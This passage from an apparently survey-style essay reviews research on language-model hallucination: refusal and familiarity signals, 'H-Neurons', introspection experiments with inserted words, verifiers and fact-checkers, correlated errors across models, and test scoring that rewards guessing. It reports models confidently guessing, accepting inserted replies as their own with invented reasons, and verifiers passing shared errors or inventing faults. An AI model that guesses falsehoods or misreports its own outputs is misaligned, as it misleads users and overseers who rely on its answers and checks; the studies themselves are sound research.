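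These additions were about twice the size of the activations they were added to, so they have the same weakness as the strong interventions on Haiku. Ferrando and colleagues also altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. This result is better evidence about normal operation, because the alteration adds nothing unusual to the activations. It suggests that many ordinary refusals depend on this direction.

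The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the directions controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning repurposed a mechanism from pretraining. The base model apparently detected unfamiliar names but lacked the habit of declining to answer, which chat training adds. If so, fine-tuning repaired this evaluation failure by connecting an existing signal to the output.

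The directions also affected how the model recalls facts. Attention heads copy information from one token to another, and in both Gemma models, certain heads attend to a name and copy facts about it to the position where the model predicts the answer. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to a known name, and adding the "known" direction increased it. The signal that triggers a refusal can therefore also interfere with finding the answer.

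### Neurons associated with hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons, the individual units in a model's feed-forward layers, instead of directions. They sampled several answers to each trivia question and measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model produced the answer itself. Using these measurements, they trained a linear classifier to separate true answers from false ones, with a penalty that drove most of its weights to zero. They called the neurons left with positive weights, which were more active during false answers, "H-Neurons".

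In six models, the H-Neuron classifier used only 1 to 35 of every 100,000 neurons. For Gemma 3 27B, it correctly classified 83.6% of trivia answers, compared with 65.2% for a classifier built on the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine, the figures were 95.9% and 58.2%. But on those questions, the H-Neurons of Llama 3.1 8B did worse than random ones, at 43.1% against 50.6%. Random neurons also did better than guessing in most tests, so information about errors isn't confined to a small group of neurons.

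Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0, which silences them, to 3. They measured how often the model:

- accepted a false premise, such as that cats have feathers
- followed misleading information in the prompt
- dropped a correct answer when the user expressed doubt
- went along with a harmful request

All four generally increased with the factor, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The trend was uneven in some models at intermediate settings.

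*H-Neurons* interprets this as over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. Inventing a birth year when asked for one would be an example. On the two-factor account, the pressure to supply an answer could outweigh a sound check, which would explain why the check sometimes fails to affect the answer. But none of the four tests measures ordinary recall. Following the prompt also isn't always a fault, since people often want a model to rely on a document they provide.

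Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, MedGemma 4B. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. The selected neurons again predicted errors, with an AUROC in Gemma of 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on Google search questions. The table shows how changing the neurons affected the percentage of factual questions answered correctly.

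| Model and questions | H-Neurons silenced | No change | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 47.2 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 47.7 | 48.6 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Silencing the neurons made the models slightly less accurate. Cavus and colleagues count this as support for a causal role, because the drop was statistically significant and silencing random neurons did not have the same effect. But one would hope that turning off the source of hallucinations would make a model more accurate. The scoring may partly explain the drop. As described, it counts any refusal as incorrect, so a model that declined instead of guessing would lose accuracy whenever its guess would have been right. Counting false answers and refusals separately would show whether this happened.

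Of the 22 selected neurons that Cavus and colleagues examined in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with neurons the classifier had not picked. When they resampled the data and reran the selection, the classifier often picked a different set. A classifier of this kind tends to choose more or less arbitrarily among correlated neurons, so its choice doesn't show that those neurons are where hallucination originates.

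### Words put in a model's mouth

Another Anthropic experiment, by Jack Lindsey, examines a check that a model makes after it answers. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likened his method of planting ideas in a model to "targeted digital neurosurgery". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the experiment in which a Claude model reads a sentence and gives the word that comes to mind. The experimenter replaces the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", then asks whether it meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually answers that it was an accident.

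To judge whether it meant an inserted reply, a model could work out again what the preceding sentence would have led it to say. It could also use activations from when it first read the sentence, which contain something like a plan for the reply. To test the second possibility, Lindsey recorded the activations typical of a model about to talk about bread and added them while Claude Opus 4.1 was reading the sentence, before the inserted reply. Claude then disowned the inserted word less often. It also made up reasons why bread had come to mind, although in one trial it backed away from its explanation.

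The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, with two main controls. Adding the activations for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so a general disturbance can't explain the result. Adding the matching activations after the inserted reply didn't either, so the timing mattered. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network, and it was larger in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 than in other Claude models.

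When Lindsey artificially changed the model's internal state, the model accepted an output as its own and explained it with a story, which looks much like confabulation. But the check that Lindsey fooled concerns whether the output is the model's own, not whether it is true. "Bread" is not a false answer to a question about what comes to mind, and the model had disowned it only because it did not match the model's earlier state.

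In an ordinary hallucination, the answer would match the model's activations. If a model writes 1847 because its activations favoured 1847, a check that compares the answer with those activations will accept it. The same check would reject the correct answer, 1851, if someone else had inserted it. ChatGPT had produced the *Varghese* citation, so even a perfect check on authorship would not have helped the lawyers.

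Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, separated the two kinds of judgement using harmless preferences. They found questions on which a model always chose the same option, such as independent games over blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for the other option into its reply. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual choice, then asked it whether someone else had written part of the reply. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on their position, and never said that someone else had written unaltered text.

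Across models, detecting an insertion was almost unrelated to returning to the usual choice, with a correlation of 0.08. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected detection, while a conflict with the model's preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual choice. When the inserted text formed the start of the visible answer, Opus 4.5 identified it as foreign but still went along with it in 28% of trials. This resembles an accurate check that had no effect on the output, although the check may have happened only because Wang and colleagues asked about authorship afterwards.

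Wang and colleagues found that, on programming tasks, success also made some models more likely to claim work as their own. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open-weight models Lindsey's question. The models still claimed about a quarter of the inserted replies. When they disowned one, they mostly cited their safety rules.

### Disputes over the injection experiments

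Most replication attempts have focused on a related experiment, in which Lindsey told a model that he might have injected a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that models could at least sometimes detect and describe the injections. Researchers disagree about what explains this.

*Introspection or entropy?* repeated the experiment on 14 open-weight models. Injecting a concept made them more inclined to say "yes" when asked whether they noticed a thought, but on average across the models, the effect was at least as large for factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" The models were no more inclined to say "yes" when the question named the injected concept than when it named a different one. The proposed explanation is that injection weakens any confident answer, which shifts a confident "no" toward "yes".

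This explanation is weaker for the experiment with inserted words, which used an unrelated word as a control. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a stronger objection, reporting that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to the text they are reading. Adding the activations for bread may therefore have had much the same effect as mentioning bread in the sentence. A model that reconsidered the sentence from scratch, without any trace of an earlier plan, would then find the inserted reply reasonable. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, which makes a gross misreading unlikely but doesn't rule out a vaguer association.

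Shiller reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models for the review *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026) and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection, but adds that outsiders can't directly examine the most plausible candidates for introspection, which are the leading companies' models. A model's failure to report a signal also doesn't show that the signal is absent. According to *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model registered injected concepts internally while denying them in its replies.

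### Evaluator or part of generation

The familiarity signal in Haiku and Gemma is a better candidate for a check on truth, because it affects whether a false answer reaches the user. But it appears at the end of the name, before the model has written any answer, so it responds to the subject of the question and can't be used to compare candidate answers. It therefore comes earlier than belief evaluation in Coltheart and Davies's model, where a person tests a hypothesis after forming it.

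Haiku's circuit is closer to the first stage of Turner and Coltheart's model of confabulation, which tags suspect content for verification. In Haiku, the tag would be on by default and a familiar name would remove it. The Karpathy error would then be an evaluation failure in which the tag was missing. In Gemma, the same familiarity signal acts on attention heads and changes how well the model retrieves facts, which supports the other reading, that familiarity is part of generation.

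An experiment could separate these readings by turning the familiarity signal down and measuring whether the model declines, and which answer it gives when the prompt forbids declining. If the signal only evaluates, refusals should rise while the forced answers stay the same. If it is part of generation, the forced answers should change too, and some correct ones should become wrong. Ferrando and colleagues' results suggest a mixture. A second experiment could block the signal's effect on the attention heads while leaving its effect on refusals intact, and then do the reverse. If researchers could change each effect without the other, checking and recall would be separable even though they share an input.

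It also matters whether the signal is specific to a fact or only to a name. If turning the signal down stops wrong answers about familiar people, a researcher would still have to count how many right answers it also stops. The steered refusal about LeBron James shows that strong enough steering can block answers to even easy questions. A more direct test would compare the "known answer" features when a user asks where Karpathy has worked and when the user asks for one of his papers. If the features are equally active for both questions, they reflect the name and can't indicate which particular fact the model lacks.

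If they do reflect only the name, a single cause could produce both faults in the Karpathy case. The model's associations with Karpathy suggest a famous deep learning paper, and its recognition of him switches off the refusal that would have stopped the answer. This would help explain why Cheang and colleagues found that association-based errors were more common for well-known subjects. Making the model more cautious about familiar names could stop such errors, but it would also prevent some correct answers and would not supply the title of a paper Karpathy wrote.

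## Tests of separate verifiers

Karpathy's name may both suggest a famous paper to Haiku and switch off its refusal. If so, asking Haiku to check its own answer may not help, because the check could depend on the same associations. A verifier is a separate model or program that judges the answer. How much it helps depends largely on whether it makes different mistakes from the model it checks.

### Models, fact-checkers and programs

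Many verifiers are language models that score answers. A reward model, trained on answers that people rated or ranked, takes a question and an answer and outputs a quality score. A general-purpose model can do a similar job if prompted to act as a judge. Neither looks anything up, so the score can only reflect the answer and what the verifier learned in training.

A retrieval-based fact-checker typically splits an answer into separate claims, searches for documents about each one, and has a language model decide whether the documents support the claim. Given the lawyers' brief, such a system would have searched a legal database for *Varghese*.

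A program can check some answers without learned judgement. A calculator can redo a sum, and a test suite can run code. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, has a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

### How many errors get past a verifier

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 of them wrong. A verifier that rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones accepts 40 wrong answers and 720 right ones, so about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it rejects only 30% of the wrong answers, it accepts 140 of them along with the same 720 right ones, and about 16% of the accepted answers are wrong, which is not much better than the 20% error rate without a verifier.

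As before, let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *d* the share of wrong answers the verifier rejects, and *f* the share of right answers it rejects. Then

error rate among accepted answers = (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) / [(1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) + *a*(1 − *f*)]

The same verifier could catch 80% of errors in one setting and 30% in another. Its developers might measure 80% on a varied set of errors, then pair it with a model that has learned many of the same falsehoods. If the model makes 200 errors and the verifier shares 125 of them, it may accept all 125. Catching 80% of the other 75 would give 60 errors, or 30% of the total.

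Adding a second verifier of the same quality helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If its mistakes are independent of the first one's, 8 wrong answers and 648 right ones remain, and the error rate falls to 1.2%. If it accepts the same 40 wrong answers but rejects a tenth of the remaining right ones, the error rate rises slightly, to 5.8%.

### An evaluator for impossible plans

One experiment took the idea of a separate evaluator directly from theories of belief. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) studied artificial agents that plan by imagining future situations in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*. They cite clinical work in which a belief formation system in the brain produces ideas and a belief evaluation system rejects the infeasible ones. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025),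 includes the same work and names the agent's "generator" and "evaluator" after these two systems. It defines delusions as obviously false ideas that an agent can't reject.

The agents are not language models. They learn by trial and error to move around a small grid, and the generator proposes situations to aim for, called targets. In an environment called SwordShieldMonster, the agent has to avoid lava, collect a sword and a shield in either order, and then defeat a monster. It can't drop either item. The generator may propose:

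- a situation that the agent can still reach
- a situation that can't occur in this world, such as a grid with no agent in it
- a situation that can occur but is now out of reach, such as having no sword after the agent has picked one up

An agent that takes the last two kinds of target seriously may make plans that depend on getting somewhere it can never go.

The evaluator estimates *D*, the number of steps the agent will need to reach target *g* from its present state *s*. After each step, to a new state *s*′, it updates its estimate:

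*D*(*s*, *g*) ← 1 + *D*(*s*′, *g*)

*D*(*s*′, *g*) is 0 if the new state achieves the target and infinite if the episode ends without achieving it. A state one step from the target therefore gets an estimate of 1, the state before it gets 2, and so on. If the target is impossible, no state has a value of 0, so repeated updates raise the estimate.

The evaluator gives a probability for each number of steps the agent might take to reach the target, from 1 to 15, and one for taking longer or never reaching it. Adding the first n probabilities gives the chance of reaching the target within n steps. If that chance is close to zero, the agent can reject the target and ask for another.

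The choice of training examples matters as much as the update rule. Agents of this kind usually learn from situations they have reached. An evaluator trained only on those never encounters an impossible target and may rate one as reachable, so it would be deluded too. Zhao and colleagues therefore took half of the training targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the generator's own proposals. Only the last group includes situations that can't occur. Simhi and colleagues' probes similarly worked better when trained on errors the model had actually made.

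Zhao and colleagues ran eight sets of experiments in two environments, with 20 runs for each result. Six of them added the evaluator to existing agents:

- Skipper already estimated whether it could reach a target, but its estimates for impossible targets were poor. In SwordShieldMonster, about 3% of the targets it generated could not occur and about 5% were out of reach. With the evaluator, it pursued such targets less often and did better on new grids after training on 50 others.
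- LEAP plans a chain of targets, so one impossible link can ruin a whole plan. In the second environment, it also chose significantly fewer impossible targets with the evaluator and did better on new grids.
- Dyna imagines single steps and learns from them as if they had happened. It had no check on what it imagined, and discarding the steps the evaluator rejected improved its performance.

The other two experiments used targets that stood for sets of situations, and the evaluator's estimates approached the true values.

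On the two-factor account, Dyna had no check and Skipper had one that misjudged its candidates. In both cases, a better evaluator reduced the harm without direct changes to the generator. The generator may still have changed indirectly, since an agent that plans better also has different experiences for its generator to learn from. Generation and evaluation are hard to change separately within a single language model.

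The evaluator could learn because the agent's attempts to reach a target provided evidence about whether it was reachable. The grids were also small enough for Zhao and colleagues to calculate the correct answers for comparison. A language model gets no evidence about a composer's birth year by repeatedly writing that the composer was born in 1847.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a verifier improves the answers of a language model. If *J* is the average accuracy over all questions, *f* the generator and *g* the verifier, the generation-verification gap is

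gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* filtered by *g*) − *J*(*f*)

They sampled 128 answers to each question, had a model score every answer, and compared the accuracy of the high-scoring answers with that of the full set. A gap of zero means filtering did not change accuracy. In most experiments, the same model generated and verified the answers.

On 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions, the gap was almost zero. Qwen2 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters answered correctly 13.9%, 29.1% and 41.5% of the time, and filtering changed these figures by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model that never learned a fact lacks the information to state or check it. But on small sudoku puzzles, where a completed grid contains everything needed to check it, filtering added 17.0 percentage points to the largest model's accuracy of 8.8%. The smaller models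 gained almost nothing, so they apparently couldn't do even this check reliably.

A gap near zero on factual questions is compatible with the evidence that P(True) predicts errors better than chance. The gap compares answers to the same question and gives every question equal weight. If a model correctly gives low scores to all 128 of its answers about the composer, the gap doesn't increase, because filtering can't produce a better answer. An AUROC calculated over many questions does increase when the model gives lower scores on questions it is likely to get wrong. A gap near zero therefore means that the check rarely helps the model find the right answer, though it might still help the model decline to give a wrong one.

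In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a clearer difference between recognising facts and recalling them. They trained eight open-weight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, with ten differently worded sentences for each. All the models learned to judge statements of the facts before they could produce the answers. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recognition also lasted better than recall.

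Retraining updated recognition less well than generation. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models with a new answer in place of the old one, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as true. For example, a retrained model might give 1851 as a composer's birth year but still accept 1847. The retraining sentences never stated that the old answer was wrong.

They also asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 about the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score about 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time when shown it, and rejected an altered score 88% of the time. At these rates, if two people disagreed about a score and one of them was right, the model would accept only the right score about 70% of the time, only the wrong score 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. With more reasoning, OpenAI's models became more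 likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

The two papers may disagree because their wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues made the wrong answers themselves, while Song and colleagues had models judge model-generated answers. If a model would have written a wrong score itself, it is probably less likely to reject that score than an arbitrary alteration, because the score is already plausible under the model.

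### Combining many weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use the same term for a different quantity. Their gap is the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer is right but the verifier selects a wrong one. A smaller gap is therefore better, whereas a larger gap is better under Song and colleagues' definition.

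The Weaver system combines up to 33 reward models and language model judges. A simple average gives a poor verifier as much weight as a good one, so Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy, mostly without labelled answers, from how often the verifiers agree.

On a set in which 80% of the answers are right, two verifiers that each approve 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones would each approve 76% of all answers. Both would approve the same answer 65.6% of the time, rather than the 57.8% expected if their approvals were independent, because right answers tend to get approval from both. With enough verifiers, one can work out how reliable each one is from such rates. Weaver also needs labels for about 1% of the questions, to estimate how many answers are right.

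Saad-Falcon and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. On average, the first answer was right 68.4% of the time and the most common answer 72.2%. The answer chosen by their verifier, Weaver, was right 87.7% of the time, and a perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%. A model with 400 million parameters, trained to imitate Weaver's scores, kept more than 98% of Weaver's accuracy while using a tiny fraction of the computation.

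Three of the four tests were multiple-choice, which limits what the result implies for hallucination. With only a few options, 100 attempts will often include the right one even if the model is guessing. With an open question, such as a birth year, the right answer may not be among the 100.

Weaver's method also assumes that verifiers' verdicts are independent of one another, given whether the answer is right. Verifiers that had all learned 1847 would violate this assumption. They would agree because they shared a misconception, and the calculation could overestimate their accuracy as a result. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding verifiers helped less as their number grew, which they attribute to correlated biases on hard examples.

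### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

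Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to share more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Replacing a weak verifier with a strong one from another company may therefore add less independence than developers expect.

Another test used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The model used as the key overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own were mistaken.

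Tan and colleagues' results are not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues'. Llama consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen's self-consistent errors, which looks much more encouraging, but Tan and colleagues included questions that Llama answered correctly, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also used open questions, which have many more possible wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, models may agree partly because they pick the same tempting wrong option, which they would not have thought of by themselves.

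*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

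*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared self-checking with checking by other models, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. Its measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. The two verifiers in the example with 1,000 questions would have gains of about 15 and 4 points. Unlike Song and colleagues' gap, verifier gain also increases when a verifier rejects answers to hard questions.

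Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers that were their own or came from a closely related model. Models accepted more of each other's wrong answers when their solutions were more alike.

Training models to reason made them better at checking other model families' solutions but reduced the gain from checking their own. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The newer models may already have caught the errors that a second check would have found, so the smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that they became worse at self-correction.

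Even a verifier from another model family helped less with factual knowledge than with mathematics and logic. Lu and colleagues give much the same explanation as Song and colleagues, that checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as stating it. Unless a different model happens to have learned the composer's birth year, it needs a source to check it.

### Fact-checkers that search for evidence

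In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested several fact-checkers on long answers with every claim labeled "supported" or "unsupported". FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore split an answer into claims and check each one separately. FIRE can search repeatedly before it decides, and VeriFastScore searches for each sentence and then judges all the claims together. EAVer, the paper's new system, groups related claims and searches only when it is uncertain about a group.

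The table shows the percentage of unsupported claims that each system wrongly marked as supported. It also shows macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights performance on supported and unsupported claims equally. People labelled the claims in FaStFact-Bench.

| System | Unsupported claims passed, VeriFastScore data | Unsupported claims passed, FaStFact-Bench | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore data | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench |
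|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 89.2% | 89.7% | 49.5 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 68.8% | 42.1% | 65.1 | 72.2 |
| FActScore | 56.6% | 47.4% | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| SAFE | 64.0% | 65.6% | 63.4 | 62.1 |
| VeriScore | 55.5% | 50.3% | 63.4 | 60.9 |
| FIRE | 64.0% | 48.1% | 63.4 | 69.3 |
| VeriFastScore | 38.3% | 36.3% | 70.6 | 65.0 |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 41.6% | 35.9% | 73.4 | 74.1 |

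Even the best systems accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. In the example with 1,000 answers, a verifier that missed 38% of errors and rejected 10% of right answers would leave about 10% of the accepted answers wrong. The table compares whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of searching. Claude Opus 4.8 without search did better on FaStFact-Bench than every search system except EAVer. An "unsupported" claim may also be true but poorly documented.

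A fact-checker can fail to find the evidence, or find it and misjudge it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated these two failures by following the evidence through a system built on a 9-billion-parameter model. They first gave the system 293 claims and small collections containing little besides the relevant passages. A single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence.

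The system nevertheless gave a verdict of "not enough information" on 34 claims that it should have judged true or false. It had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model gave no definite verdict in 15 of those 33 cases. In the other 18, it gave one, but a set of automatic rules overturned it.

One of the claims was that Labor Day can't honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system found a sentence stating that the holiday does, and the model's written reasoning correctly concluded that the claim was false. But the model then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because it had marked no passage as supporting the claim, the rules changed the verdict to "not enough information". A separate verifier can therefore reach the correct judgement and fail to output it, just as a model can fail to act on a sound internal check.

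When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with the full ones, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. More elaborate search procedures used more computation but did not recover the loss. *EAVer* also reports cases in which a system had enough evidence but gave the wrong verdict, and Zheng and colleagues trained the system further on 794 corrected examples of such cases. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that accuracy also depends on how the evidence is arranged in the model's input.

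### Critics that invent faults

A verifier may also report a fault that doesn't exist and so reject a right answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of computer code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that the locations of these errors were known. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned from their ratings.

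CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. But it also reported many more trivial or imaginary problems than people did, and the imaginary ones are themselves hallucinations.

Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but they did not know which balance was best. In the example with 1,000 answers, a stricter verifier might catch 95% of the errors, so that only 2% of the accepted answers were wrong, but reject 40% of the right answers, or 320 of them.

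People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer imaginary problems. They checked its comments and often deleted them. This checking works for code because a programmer can run the program or read the manual to see whether a reported bug is real.

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Without a critique, second reviewers found problems that serious in 6% of the "flawless" answers. CriticGPT therefore seems to have found errors that people had missed, though a persuasive critique may also have influenced the second reviewers.

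### Proof checkers and why everyday facts lack them

A proof checker avoids these problems because it doesn't accept invalid proofs. In the formula for accepted answers, *d* is then 1 and the error rate is zero, however unreliable the generator is. If only one attempt in 1,000 is valid, generating proofs until the checker accepts one takes longer, but the accepted proof is still valid.

This allowed mathematicians to accept a proof far too long to check by hand. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified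 it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. Nobody had to trust Claude, because the checker's result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. People still had to confirm that the theorem as written in Lean was the one they meant.

Lean can do this because a proof contains everything needed to judge it, apart from a fixed set of rules and starting assumptions. The sentence "She was born in 1847" doesn't contain the evidence for its own truth. It has the same form as "She was born in 1851", and which of them is true depends on when she was born. A program could confirm that 1851 matches an entry in a biographical dictionary, but not that the entry is correct. Adding the entry to Lean as a starting assumption wouldn't help, because Lean would accept whatever followed from it, true or false.

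A nearly complete record, such as a legal database, can work almost like a proof checker for some kinds of facts, but most everyday claims have no such record. Sources may be missing, out of date or in conflict, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. A person or program has to decide which source to trust and whether it supports the claim, and that judgement can be wrong.

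## Training and deployment evidence on the decision to answer

A system without a proof checker or a complete record often has to decide whether to answer while it is still unsure. Suppose a model's best guess for the composer's birth year is 1847, and it correctly estimates that this guess has a 40% chance of being right. It may still answer "1847" because its training rewarded right answers and gave no reward for "I don't know".

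If the date is wrong, this is an evaluation failure by the definitions used so far, since the model's doubt didn't stop a false candidate. But a model whose doubt had no influence on its output would give the date at any level of confidence, whereas the guessing model might decline at 5% and answer at 40%. The guessing model's judgement works and affects what it writes, but its threshold for answering is too low for someone who needs the right date.

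One could call the threshold for answering a third factor, because two models with identical candidates and identical judgements would state different numbers of falsehoods if only one had learned to guess. The clinical theory has no such factor because it explains what patients believe, and a person can guess without believing the guess. For reducing hallucination, the label matters less than whether a method changes a model's candidates, its judgement of them or its willingness to answer.

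### How right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of language models encourage guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best candidate has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and declining earns none. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever *p* is above zero, even if the model is guessing a birthday with a one in 365 chance of being right. A model that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain will score lower on average than an otherwise identical model that guesses.

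Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined scored answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale, but its grading guide may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. They doubt that adding more tests for hallucination would help much while the main tests reward guesses.

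"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example of guessing in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, in January, June and July, although the birthday is in autumn. The variation suggests that the model's probability was spread over many dates. It doesn't show that the model judged any of them doubtful, or that it answered because of how tests are scored. The paper's argument that scoring rewards guessing is mathematically sound, but how well it explains a particular model's behavior depends on how far the developers trained or selected that model for high test scores.

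### A penalty that sets the threshold

Suppose that a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, while a right answer still earns one and "I don't know" earns nothing. The average score for answering is

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, set *k*/(1 + *k*) equal to *t* and solve for *k*:

*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

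The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. ("Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) At *t* = 0.75, an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average, so the model should decline. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the same answer would score 0.6 on average.

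Some exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions, which otherwise don't specify how cautious a model should be. A single model could then perform best at every threshold.

Stating the threshold also lets experimenters study willingness to answer separately. If a model declines more often when *t* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and mostly withholds wrong answers, its judgement is useful and affects its output. If it withholds right and wrong answers at the same rate, its judgement is poor. If it still answers everything, it may have high confidence in every answer, or its confidence may not affect its output.

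### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward for right answers and nothing else, which builds right-or-wrong scoring into the training itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a reward for accurate statements of confidence. If *q* is the confidence the model states, and *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

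reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% confidence earns 0.2 on average, and stating 60% earns 0.36. In general, if an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model does best by stating *p*, which earns *p*² on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

With a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, the model could score better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong. The honest 60% answer would earn about −0.07, while a knowingly wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0.

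Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two-thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, by grouping answers with similar confidence.

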